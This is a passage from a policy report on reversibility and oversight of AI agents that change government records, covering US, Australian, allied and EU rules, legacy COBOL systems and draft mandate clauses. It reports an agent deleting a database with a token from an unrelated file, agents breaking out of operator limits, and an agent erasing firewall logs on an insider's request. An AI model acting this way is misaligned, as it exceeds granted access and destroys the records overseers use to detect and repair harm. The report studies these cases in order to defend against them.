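M-25-21 applies only to the parts of a system that use AI. The database that the agent changes, its history tables and its backups fall under other rules. The definition of AI also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so an ordinary script could cut the same 40,000 payments without being subject to any of the seven practices. The memorandum binds federal executive agencies, but not the state offices that run Medicaid and food assistance unless they act on a federal agency's behalf. It does not cover national security systems, and it creates no rights for the public, so someone whose payment was cut could not sue to enforce it.

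M-25-21 remains the main federal policy for agents because OMB's later technology memoranda address other subjects. It covers agents because its definition includes fully autonomous systems. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) deals with the accuracy and political neutrality of language models, and *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) deals with oversight of technology and wasteful spending.

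AI agents may soon handle more of the public's dealings with the government. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) reports that an executive order of September 29, 2026 created America.gov, a portal where people can ask questions in plain language and, where authorized and technically possible, complete transactions. Agencies keep custody of their own records, so if the portal misinterprets a request and cancels someone's benefit, the agency that holds the record will presumably have to restore it.

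### Backup and recovery controls in the federal baselines

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 covers backups. The act and the standards that implement it require civilian agencies to start from NIST's low, moderate or high baseline, which they may adjust if they document why. M-25-21 leaves this process in place, including the rule that an official must authorize a system before it operates.

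NIST left the dual-authorization controls out of every baseline, but it put the main contingency controls in all three:

| Control | Requirement | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-4 | Test the contingency plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CP-9 | Back up data at a frequency that fits the recovery targets, and protect the backups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CP-9(1) | Test that backups are reliable and intact | No | Yes | Yes |
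| CP-9(2) | Use a sample of backup data to restore selected functions during a test | No | No | Yes |
| CP-10 | Recover the system to a known state within a set time after a disruption, compromise or failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CP-10(2) | Recover transactions, if the system is based on them | No | Yes | Yes |

The transaction recovery required by CP-10(2) undoes only transactions that a crash leaves unfinished, using the database's log. It would not reverse the agent's 40,000 cuts, which were all finished transactions. If the database crashed that evening, a system that met CP-10(2) would restore every wrong amount.

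CP-10 has a similar gap. If its own recovery targets allow it, an agency can meet the control by restoring last midnight's copy, even though this would erase 3,000 correct changes by clerks. The agency also decides how often to make backups and how long to keep them, so it can comply and still have no copy from before an error that went unnoticed for a month.

The testing requirements depend on how the agency rates its system. A moderate rating requires the agency to check that its backups are intact, and only a high rating also requires staff to restore something from them. Korea's data center fire showed the harm in finding out late how long a restore takes, so it would be sensible for an agency with a moderate rating to include a restore in the contingency test that CP-4 requires.

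NIST can also adapt its catalog to a particular technology through an overlay, a document that adds to or adjusts a baseline. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. An overlay for agents would be a natural place to require software to save each value before an agent changes it. The overlay would bind an agency only if the agency adopted it or OMB required its use.

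### Six cybersecurity agencies on reversibility

The strongest official endorsement of reversible design comes from cybersecurity agencies in five countries. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cybersecurity centers of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported its release on May 1. The guidance, which is addressed to government, critical infrastructure operators and industry, advises organizations to plan for agents that behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", until security practices and standards mature.

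The six agencies also say that organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That conflicts with OMB's rules, which presume that deciding someone's continued eligibility for a benefit is high-impact but let an agency use AI for it if the agency follows the minimum practices. An agency that followed the joint guidance would keep the agent away from payment amounts. Two of the six agencies are American, but the guidance is not binding, so a benefits office under pressure to cut costs can follow OMB and disregard it.

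The guidance uses rollback in three senses. Developers should keep earlier versions of an agent so that they can return to "known-good agent behaviours" when it becomes unpredictable. Operators should reduce its autonomy and access after failures. People should also be able to reverse an agent's actions once it has finished a task. Only the third sense matters for the 40,000 recipients, because the other two leave the $900 amounts in the database. The guidance mentions it in a single list item, without explaining what the software would have to store, and makes no recommendation on backups.

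The guidance is more specific about approvals, recommending that people approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers should decide which actions these are, because an agent might exempt its own. Organizations should also classify actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. The guidance proposes no classes, but the five that Waghmare and Sufi drew up would work. A rule requiring approval only for deletions would not have covered the 40,000 cuts, which deleted no records. To include them, the agency would have had to recognize that wrongly lowering a payment is a serious error too.

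Repair depends on the log, so the paper recommends preventing agents from writing to logs and having a person review any request to delete one before it is carried out. In one example, an agent that installs software updates has write access to all files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The paper also warns that when several agents share a task such as approving payments, scattered logs can make it hard to tell which agent caused an error. Staff at the benefits agency would then know that 40,000 payments were wrong but not which other changes came from the same fault.

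To limit the scale of mistakes, the guidance recommends starting agents with little access and expanding it in phases, isolating risky agents from one another, and using rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks. It does not suggest capping the number of records an agent may change. The agent in the example needed only eight hours with a valid login, and each of its changes was small.

### Australia's kill switches and last known safe state

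Australia has written more detailed rules for its own agencies. On June 4, 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets the government's technology standards, announced an addition to its AI technical standard that covers agents. The original standard advised agencies to support AI systems with business continuity plans and rollback, according to Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*.

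In its overview of the addition, the Digital Transformation Agency recommends kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning to halt an agent quickly, contain the harm and restore "the last known safe state". It attributes this to criterion 147, on shutting down an AI system, but the criterion's text mentions neither kill switches nor rollback. Under the criterion, agencies are to shut down each agent's processes, delete its data and memory, and make sure that its tools and logs are "properly removed or repurposed".

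Taken literally, that instruction could make a repair harder. If staff shut down the faulty benefits agent on the evening of the error and remove its log, they lose the list of people whose payments it cut. Its saved notes are also useful because they may contain the misread rule. Before it decommissions anything, an agency should copy the log and notes to storage that the shutdown won't affect, and keep them until it has paid all the arrears.

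The Digital Transformation Agency's criterion AGT.3.4, listed under "Agencies must", requires agencies to build in fail-safes and feedback loops, and gives automatic rollbacks, redundant checks and alerts as examples. Agencies must also set minimum technical requirements for kill switches, link the switches to operational controls and make sure that fail-safes can be audited. The stated aim is for the agent or agentic system to "recover gracefully", which concerns the system more than the people whose records it changed.

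The Digital Transformation Agency explains that an agency must satisfy every required criterion to meet the original standard, while the explanatory notes below a criterion are not mandatory unless the standard specifies it. The fail-safes are therefore required, but the list that mentions rollback looks like an explanatory note, so an agency could probably comply with alerts and redundant checks and no rollback.

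It is also unclear whether agencies have to meet the standard. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* describes itself as best practice guidance but says agencies that use agents are "expected to apply" it. That is stronger than the wording used when the original standard came out, when the agency "encouraged" others to start using it, according to IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*. However, the addendum sets no deadline and no penalty comparable to OMB's order to discontinue a non-compliant use.

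Australia also allows more autonomy than the joint guidance its own cybersecurity agency led. Australia's overview accepts agents running by themselves while people watch and step in when needed. A supervisor could not watch 5,000 changes an hour, more than one a second, so this arrangement needs the automatic stop and the saved amounts even more than one in which a clerk approves each change.

### The October 2026 practices for agent incidents

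On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in which an agent breaks out of the limits its operators have set. According to the National Law Review (2026), they define such an incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's controls on its task or on human oversight. The deletion of PocketOS's database by an agent using a token from an unrelated file would probably meet this definition, but the benefits agent's error probably would not, because that agent was doing its assigned task with its own login.

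The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For recovery, an organization should take these steps before it restarts an agent:

1. Rebuild the agent's model, code and tool settings from verified copies.
2. Fix or report any weakness that the agent exploited.
3. Check that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work.
4. Confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.
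5. Document the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

A benefits agency could usefully copy the replay in step 4. Staff would run the agent's log from the day of the error against the new controls to see how many changes it makes before they stop it. If the new limit stops the replay after 100 cuts, the agency knows that another failure of that kind would make 100 cuts. If the replay stops only after 10,000, the agency needs a lower limit before it restarts the agent. The replay doesn't test the controls against faults that make the agent behave differently.

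All five steps are about making the agent safe to use again. The practices also tell organizations to notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines with their staff, but they leave those parties to repair the damage. The main audience is organizations that train or test agents, though the practices may also apply to those that use them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as aiming them particularly at unreleased advanced agents with reduced safeguards. The practices are voluntary and carry a disclaimer that they are not legal or compliance guidance. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects courts and insurers to use them anyway as a measure of reasonable care.

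An executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the victims are mostly outsiders. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, he counts about 30 incidents that AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party, including Services Australia's Medicare portal. His company has an interest in the subject, but his point about delay is practical. He reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. If an agency locks each backup for 90 days and learns on day 84 that an outside agent changed its records, it has less than a week to use its last clean copy.

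NIST based the practices on its general guide to incident response, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, and plans to update that guide for AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, while a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. The 40,000 wrong cuts would belong in the second part, since no security breach caused them. That part could include finding everyone affected and repairing their records as a standard step in the response.

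### The six texts compared

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can override or reverse their output and stop the systems safely. The EU has postponed this duty for systems that decide on public benefits from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

In the table, "undo" means reversing what an AI system or program did to people's records, and a "limit on scale" means a cap on how many records it can change.

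| Text | Undo | Override | Tested restore | Limit on scale | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | No, though people can appeal when appropriate | Yes, with a fail-safe when practicable | No | No, except that exempt pilots must be small | Yes, for federal agencies, with waivers |
| NIST contingency controls | Only unfinished transactions, in moderate and high systems | No | Yes in high systems; moderate systems must check that backups are intact | No | Yes, for federal civilian systems, though agencies can adjust the baseline |
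| Joint guidance of May 2026 | Recommended, without details | Recommended, with human approval for costly actions | No, though it recommends testing incident response | No cap on records, but rate limits and phased access | No |
| Australia's addendum | Automatic rollback is an example of a fail-safe | Yes, including kill switches | No | No cap on records, but limits on tools and access | Agencies are "expected to apply" it |
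| October 2026 incident practices | No; they cover rebuilding the agent | Recommended, including automatic shutdown | No, though they recommend testing the controls before a restart | No cap on records, but limits on access | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, the overseer must be able to reverse an output | Yes, including a way to stop the system | No | No | Yes, from December 2, 2027 for benefit decisions |

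## Legacy systems and what a reversibility mandate would have to say

No binding US rule in 2026 requires a federal agency to save each value before an AI agent overwrites it. A rule that did would have to work on software that is often decades old, because agencies keep some of their most important records in it.

### Systems from 1964 onward

GAO asked 24 agencies to name the old systems they most needed to replace, received a list of 69, and scored each on age, hardware, programming language, security and cost. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) describes the 11 highest-scoring systems. They were about 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used old programming languages such as COBOL, a business language from around 1960.

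The oldest system, which the Defense Department uses to manage and pay contracts, dates from 1964. The department announced in 2000 that it would retire the system by October 2002, but it is still running, and the average age of its developers and specialists is over 60. An IRS system for business tax accounts dates from 1965 and costs $331.8 million a year. GAO withholds the systems' names for security reasons, but the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* identifies the IRS system as the Business Master File.

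The 24 agencies planned to spend about $83 billion operating and maintaining existing systems in fiscal year 2025, or 79% of their IT budgets, leaving about $22 billion for everything new. GAO could not determine how much of the $83 billion goes to old systems, because OMB does not ask agencies to report it.

Three Social Security Administration systems are on the list of 69 but not among the worst 11. They are 39, 43 and 50 years old, and SSA expects the work on one of them to take at least ten more years. The agency has more than 60 million lines of COBOL, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration’s software* (2025). WIRED's report, republished by Reader Supported News as *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, adds that SSA built its own database system in the 1980s and had not substantially updated its core systems since, according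 to the agency's 2017 modernization plan.

In March 2025 DOGE reportedly planned to rewrite the Social Security Administration's (SSA) COBOL code within months. House Democrats asked SSA's inspector general's office to investigate whether that could disrupt payments to more than 70 million people, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Slashdot's *AI Tackles Aging COBOL Systems as Legacy Code Expertise Dwindles* summarizes a Bloomberg report of a slower plan, a three-year, $1 billion upgrade assisted by AI. An MS NOW opinion piece, *DOGE’s new plan to overhaul the Social Security Administration*, argues that COBOL on mainframes suits an agency that processes large batches of data, and that steady improvement works better than replacement. A mandate should therefore assume that much of the old code will still be running in ten years.

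### Batch runs, overwritten files and shared logins

Many old systems do their main work at night. During the day the system collects the clerks' entries in a transaction file. In the evening a program reads that file, updates the master file that holds every recipient's record, calculates payments and writes the files for the Treasury and other agencies. By the time staff see a wrong result in the morning, those files may already have been sent. To reverse one change, a clerk enters the opposite change and waits another night. Rerunning the whole batch takes hours, and the agency may not have enough time before the next run.

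The delay also helps. If the AI agent in the running example enters its 40,000 cuts between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. and someone notices by 5 p.m., staff can take them out of the transaction file before the run begins at 8 p.m. and changes any master records.

After a batch run updates the amounts in a master file, the file may hold no trace of the earlier ones. Tape systems read the old master file and wrote a new one, so operators could keep the last few tapes. On a disk, a program can overwrite the record in place, so that a new amount of $900 replaces the old $1,200. The records often have a fixed length, with no room for an earlier amount or a "deleted at" date. Adding a field shifts everything after it, so programmers have to find, change and retest every program that reads the file.

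Shared logins make it hard to tell who changed what. A newer application in front of an old system often signs in to it with one account for all its users. The old system's log then lists the same account for the clerks' 3,000 correct changes and the agent's 40,000 wrong ones. Agencies told GAO that eight of the 11 systems cannot adopt zero trust, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the agency's network.

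Newer software can lose the same information. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a person who gives a task to a planning agent, which passes part of it to another agent. Existing permission systems usually identify only the last caller. Tallam proposes recording the whole chain and giving each link fewer powers than the one before it. Tallam has tested the core of this design but not a full system with a live agent.

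### Adding undo without replacing the system

An agency can add three kinds of protection around an old system while leaving most of its code alone.

Change capture software reads the database's journal, a log of old and new values, and copies each change to a separate history table. This covers changes by clerks and batch programs as well as the agent's. It misses files that programs write without going through the database, and changes by batch jobs that turn the journal off to save time. It rarely shows the reason for a change, and with a shared login it doesn't show who made it. Commercial products read the journals of common databases, so an agency that built its own database, as SSA did, may have to write its own capture software. Change capture also cannot block a change.

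A service in front of the old system can record each change an agent makes. The agent loses its direct login and can only send requests to the service, which saves the current amount with the agent's name and reason before writing the new one. Anthropic promotes AI tools that write such wrappers around old components, according to TechRadar's *COBOL modernization no longer requires years of consultant work*. The service doesn't record changes that clerks make on the old screens or that the nightly batch run makes afterward. Suppose the agent lowers a woman's benefit, and that night the batch run lowers her housing supplement as a result. The service has saved her old benefit amount but not her old supplement, so if staff restore only the saved value, her supplement stays too low.

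A holding table delays the agent's changes to the old system. The agent writes to the table, and a separate program checks the entries and releases them into the transaction file, perhaps a day later. Staff can cancel any entry before then, so this is the only one of the three that prevents a wrong change. The table offers no protection after release. A held change can become outdated if a clerk edits the same record in the meantime, so the release program has to check that the old amount is still there. The agent may also look up the record, see that nothing has changed, and enter the cut again, so it needs to see the held entries as well as the master file.

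A benefits agency would probably do best to use all three, with change capture on the whole database, the service for every agent, and the holding table for reductions and terminations.

### What AI-assisted conversion can contribute

AI systems got much better at converting old code in 2026, at least on their makers' tests. *Legacy Bench*, by Factory, which sells AI coding agents, found that moving COBOL programs to Java, Rust or C++ "rarely works". The best model tested, GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 34.8% of the COBOL tasks. In October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 97.9% of the tasks in its own migration test at a high reasoning setting and 86.6% at a low one. Playtech's *GPT-6.1 Sol face un salt uriaș în programare* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 5.4% at the low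 setting, and that a task counted as a success only if the new program passed every hidden test with identical output.

The tests differ, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable, and nobody independent has validated OpenAI's, as Exame's *OpenAI avança nos códigos antigos que ainda movem bancos* (2026) points out. OpenAI says that production software still needs expert review. If 97.9% of converted programs behaved like the originals, an agency that converted 5,000 would get about 105 that did not, and many of those would run without an error message.

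Exame gives OpenAI's example of an old program that cuts off fractions of a cent and a new one that rounds them. A 2% increase on $1,200.35 comes to $1,224.357, so the old program pays $1,224.35 and the new one $1,224.36. Across a million recipients, about half would get one cent more, or $5,000 a month. The money is trivial, but a comparison of the two programs would list 500,000 differences, and staff could easily miss a serious error among them.

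*COBOL-Coder* (2026) found that a model trained on COBOL did much better than general models, but that human oversight and knowledge of the surrounding system were still essential. *IRONPROOF* (2026) adds an automated check that the translated program is equivalent to the original. This is the right idea, though its author declares a financial interest in the product. A 2024 study at the Defense Department recommended automated translation for the department's 1964 contract system, and a trial has begun. Practitioners add that the machines matter as much as the code. IT Brew's *How IT pros should handle the great COBOL transition* notes that systems such as state unemployment claims cannot go offline for long.

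Even a perfect conversion from COBOL to Java would not add undo. A Java program that overwrites the $1,200 exactly as the COBOL program did would pass a test for identical behavior. An agency that pays for conversion should therefore make saving earlier values a new requirement and test for it separately. AI tools may be more useful sooner for reading old code, since they can trace which programs write to the payment amount. Agencies need a list of those programs to comply with any rule on reversibility. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, attributes COBOL's survival to the decades of business rules and data links around it, which also make the list hard to draw up by hand.

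### Eight draft clauses

The draft below covers AI agents that can change government records. An agency could apply most of it to scripts, which can do the same damage.

1. **Inventory.** The agency lists every action that an agent's login can perform, with every letter, payment and data transfer that follows from it.
2. **Class.** The agency states how far each action can be undone, and until when. Any action without a stated class counts as irreversible.
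3. **Saved value.** Before an agent changes a record, software saves the earlier value where no agent can alter it and reads it back. If this fails, the change does not go ahead.
4. **Undo window.** The agency keeps saved values for at least one payment cycle plus 60 days, within the limits of its records schedule. It holds notices of reductions for at least 24 hours.
5. **Two approvers.** Two people who did not give the agent its task approve any action that the agency cannot undo.
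6. **Cap.** Software limits how many people all agents together may affect in a day, with a lower limit for reductions and terminations. Two officials may approve a plan in advance that raises the limit for one operation.
7. **Drills.** At least once a year, staff repair planted errors and restore a full copy. The agency publishes how long each took and what was lost.
8. **Waivers.** A senior official may waive a clause for one system for up to a year. The agency publishes the reason, the number of people affected and the substitute protection. Nobody may waive the saved-value clause for an agent that changes payments.

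### The clauses on the day of the 40,000 cuts

If the rule had been in force at the hypothetical benefits agency, the inventory would have shown that lowering a benefit amount also prints a letter and sends a new income figure to the food program. A list of the agent's tools would have shown only "update amount". An auditor can check the inventory by performing each action in a test copy and comparing every file before and after.

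The agency would have classed a cut as restorable only until the payment file leaves. If staff had forgotten to class another action, such as ending someone's entitlement, the default would have required two approvals for it. An omission slows the agency down instead of exposing recipients. The clause still lets an agency choose a lenient class, and Sufi's recheck of the draft tool registry found many ratings too lenient, so someone outside the project should set the classes.

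The saved-value clause would have preserved all 40,000 earlier amounts with the agent's name beside them. It also requires confirmation that the amounts were saved, which matters if storage fails. If the history table had filled up at 11 a.m., three hours into the agent's day, software that didn't check would have let the agent make another 25,000 cuts without saving the earlier amounts. Tallam's design likewise blocks an action unless every part of the system confirms that it has done its job.

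The 24-hour hold would have kept all the letters inside the agency. If nobody had noticed until payday, the hold would have expired weeks earlier. The agency could still have restored every amount from the saved values, which it would have had for another two months, but the recipients would already have read the letters.

The approval clause has to specify which actions it covers, because an agency can't recall a letter once it is sent, and approvers could not keep up with 10,000 routine letters a day. If the clause covers only reductions, terminations and disclosures of sensitive data, the load is small. The example agency normally makes about 240 reductions a day, and two approvers could each read all of them in eight hours. On the day of the error, their queue would have grown by 5,000 requests an hour, so they would have known something was wrong without opening any.

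A cap of 1,000 reductions a day would have stopped the agent after 12 minutes. Large corrections, such as SSA's work on millions of Social Security number records, need the advance plan because they would exceed any sensible daily limit. *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security number database files* (Robles, 2026) reports that at least one group has raised concerns about that work.

A drill would have shown whether the agency could use its saved values. If staff had taken three days to repair 500 planted errors, the agency would have known that repairing 40,000 would take 240 days at that rate, and that it needed better tools before it gave an agent access. The clause requires a repair as well as a full restore because a full restore alone would erase the clerks' work from that day.

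If the agency's old database could not save values reliably, the agency could not get a waiver for this agent, but the agent could still draft changes for a clerk to enter. For other clauses, officials may object that publishing a waiver shows attackers where a system is weak. GAO has withheld system names because of this kind of concern. The notice can name the program and the clause and leave out the technical details.

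### Memorandum, control, contract or statute

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum | Federal executive agencies | OMB can issue it quickly and set a deadline | A later administration can withdraw it, and it misses most state offices |
| NIST control | Federal systems whose baseline includes it | Assessors already test systems against NIST's catalog | Agencies may adjust the baseline, and can ignore a control that is in none |
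| Procurement clause | Suppliers under new contracts | It can make saved values and drills a condition of payment | It misses software the agency wrote itself |
| Statute | Whomever Congress names, including states that take federal money | It outlasts administrations and can give people a right to repair | Congress is slow to pass and update it |

OMB's record on old systems shows the risk of relying on a memorandum alone. In 2016 GAO recommended that OMB direct agencies to identify the systems they needed to modernize. OMB drafted guidance but never issued it, and in 2024 it said it considered the recommendation closed. After nine years, GAO asked Congress to act instead. NIST, by contrast, already has dual authorization in its control catalog, but no baseline requires it.

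A procurement clause reaches suppliers directly. In the FedScoop article *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioral scientist who advises organizations on adopting AI, proposes that every agent come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, the data it can access and the actions it can take without approval. Contracting officers and chief information officers would have to approve any increase in that authority. The statement resembles the inventory clause, and a buyer could add the class of each action to it. But a contract is enforceable mainly by the agency that signed it, and that agency may prefer a cheaper product without reversibility.

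A statute, technical standards and contracts work best together. Congress would set out, in a few sentences, the duties to save earlier values, find everyone an error affected and publish waivers. It should leave out numerical requirements because statutes become outdated. The federal records law, for instance, did not mention deletion until 2014. NIST would write the tests, and contracts would apply them to suppliers. OMB could impose the same duties on federal agencies by memorandum now, without waiting for Congress.

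### Whether a person must always approve

Tsipursky's authority ladder has three levels. At the bottom, an AI system reads and advises while a person acts. In the middle, an agent may take reversible actions within a narrow area, with short-lived credentials and a full log. At the top, an agent may alter important records, contact outsiders without review or make decisions with legal or financial consequences, but only after independent evaluation and with strong isolation, monitoring and tested incident response. He argues that the ladder can speed up adoption because leaders delegate more when they know they can stop the system.

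The ladder is sensible, but the benefits agent would be at the top level, where none of the listed controls saves the earlier value. An agency could evaluate, isolate and monitor the agent as he proposes and still be unable to restore 40,000 amounts. The middle level also depends on who decides whether an action is reversible. The clauses on saved values and classes would fill both gaps.

At a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, two officials disagreed about human involvement in AI. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a person "has always to be in the loop", according to MeriTalk (2026). He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, with the adult still responsible for what happens, as Will reported. Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security work at the Agriculture Department, replied in effect that cuts to staff and contract support have left no people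 to do this. He wants agents to do the work and report back.

Rojas said he would not give an agent his own privileges, and would let one run on its own only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks, and kept them well separated from the outside. He also favors regulation, citing railroads and nuclear energy. But these are mainly defenses against intruders and excess access. The benefits agent had a valid login and stayed within its permissions, so network monitoring would probably have shown nothing unusual.

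Phogat is right that responsibility stays with people, but having them approve everything is a poor way to exercise it because it causes approval fatigue. Reviewing only the reductions takes two people, or ten if each review takes ten minutes. Rojas could probably find two. Staff could check a sample of the other cases afterward, but this is safe only if the agency has saved the old values and can restore them. Removing people from the approval step therefore makes reversible design more necessary.

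### Cost, delay and false confidence

Money is the most practical objection. Defense officials told GAO that they had tried for years to get funding to modernize the 1964 system, without success. Congress created a modernization fund in 2017, but by December 2023, 24 projects that expected to save about $756 million in total had saved only about $14.8 million. A mandate to replace old systems would mostly lead to waivers. The draft clauses require less, because they apply only where an agency chooses to let an agent write to a system. Storing the old values costs almost nothing, but building and testing the service in front of the old system requires programmers who are hard to find. Agencies would have to count this work as part of the cost of the agent, and those that cannot afford it could limit the agent to drafting.

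Tsipursky, among others, also worries about delay, and says employees should not have to wait for useful tools because approval cycles lag behind the technology. The clauses do not restrict advisory tools, and they let an agent enter an award at once. They do delay cuts, but recipients will seldom object to that. Wrong awards will therefore take effect faster than wrong cuts, and some people will have to repay money they have already spent.

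The objection about false confidence is harder to answer. An official who sees an action labelled "reversible" may give an agent more cases and fewer reviewers, even though restoring a payment doesn't undo an eviction. Treating actions as irreversible by default and publishing drill results reduce this risk, because the label then depends on measured results instead of a supplier's promise. But drills measure only how fast staff repair errors they know to look for, not how long a real error would go unnoticed. The agency therefore also has to publish how each real error was found and how many days that took.
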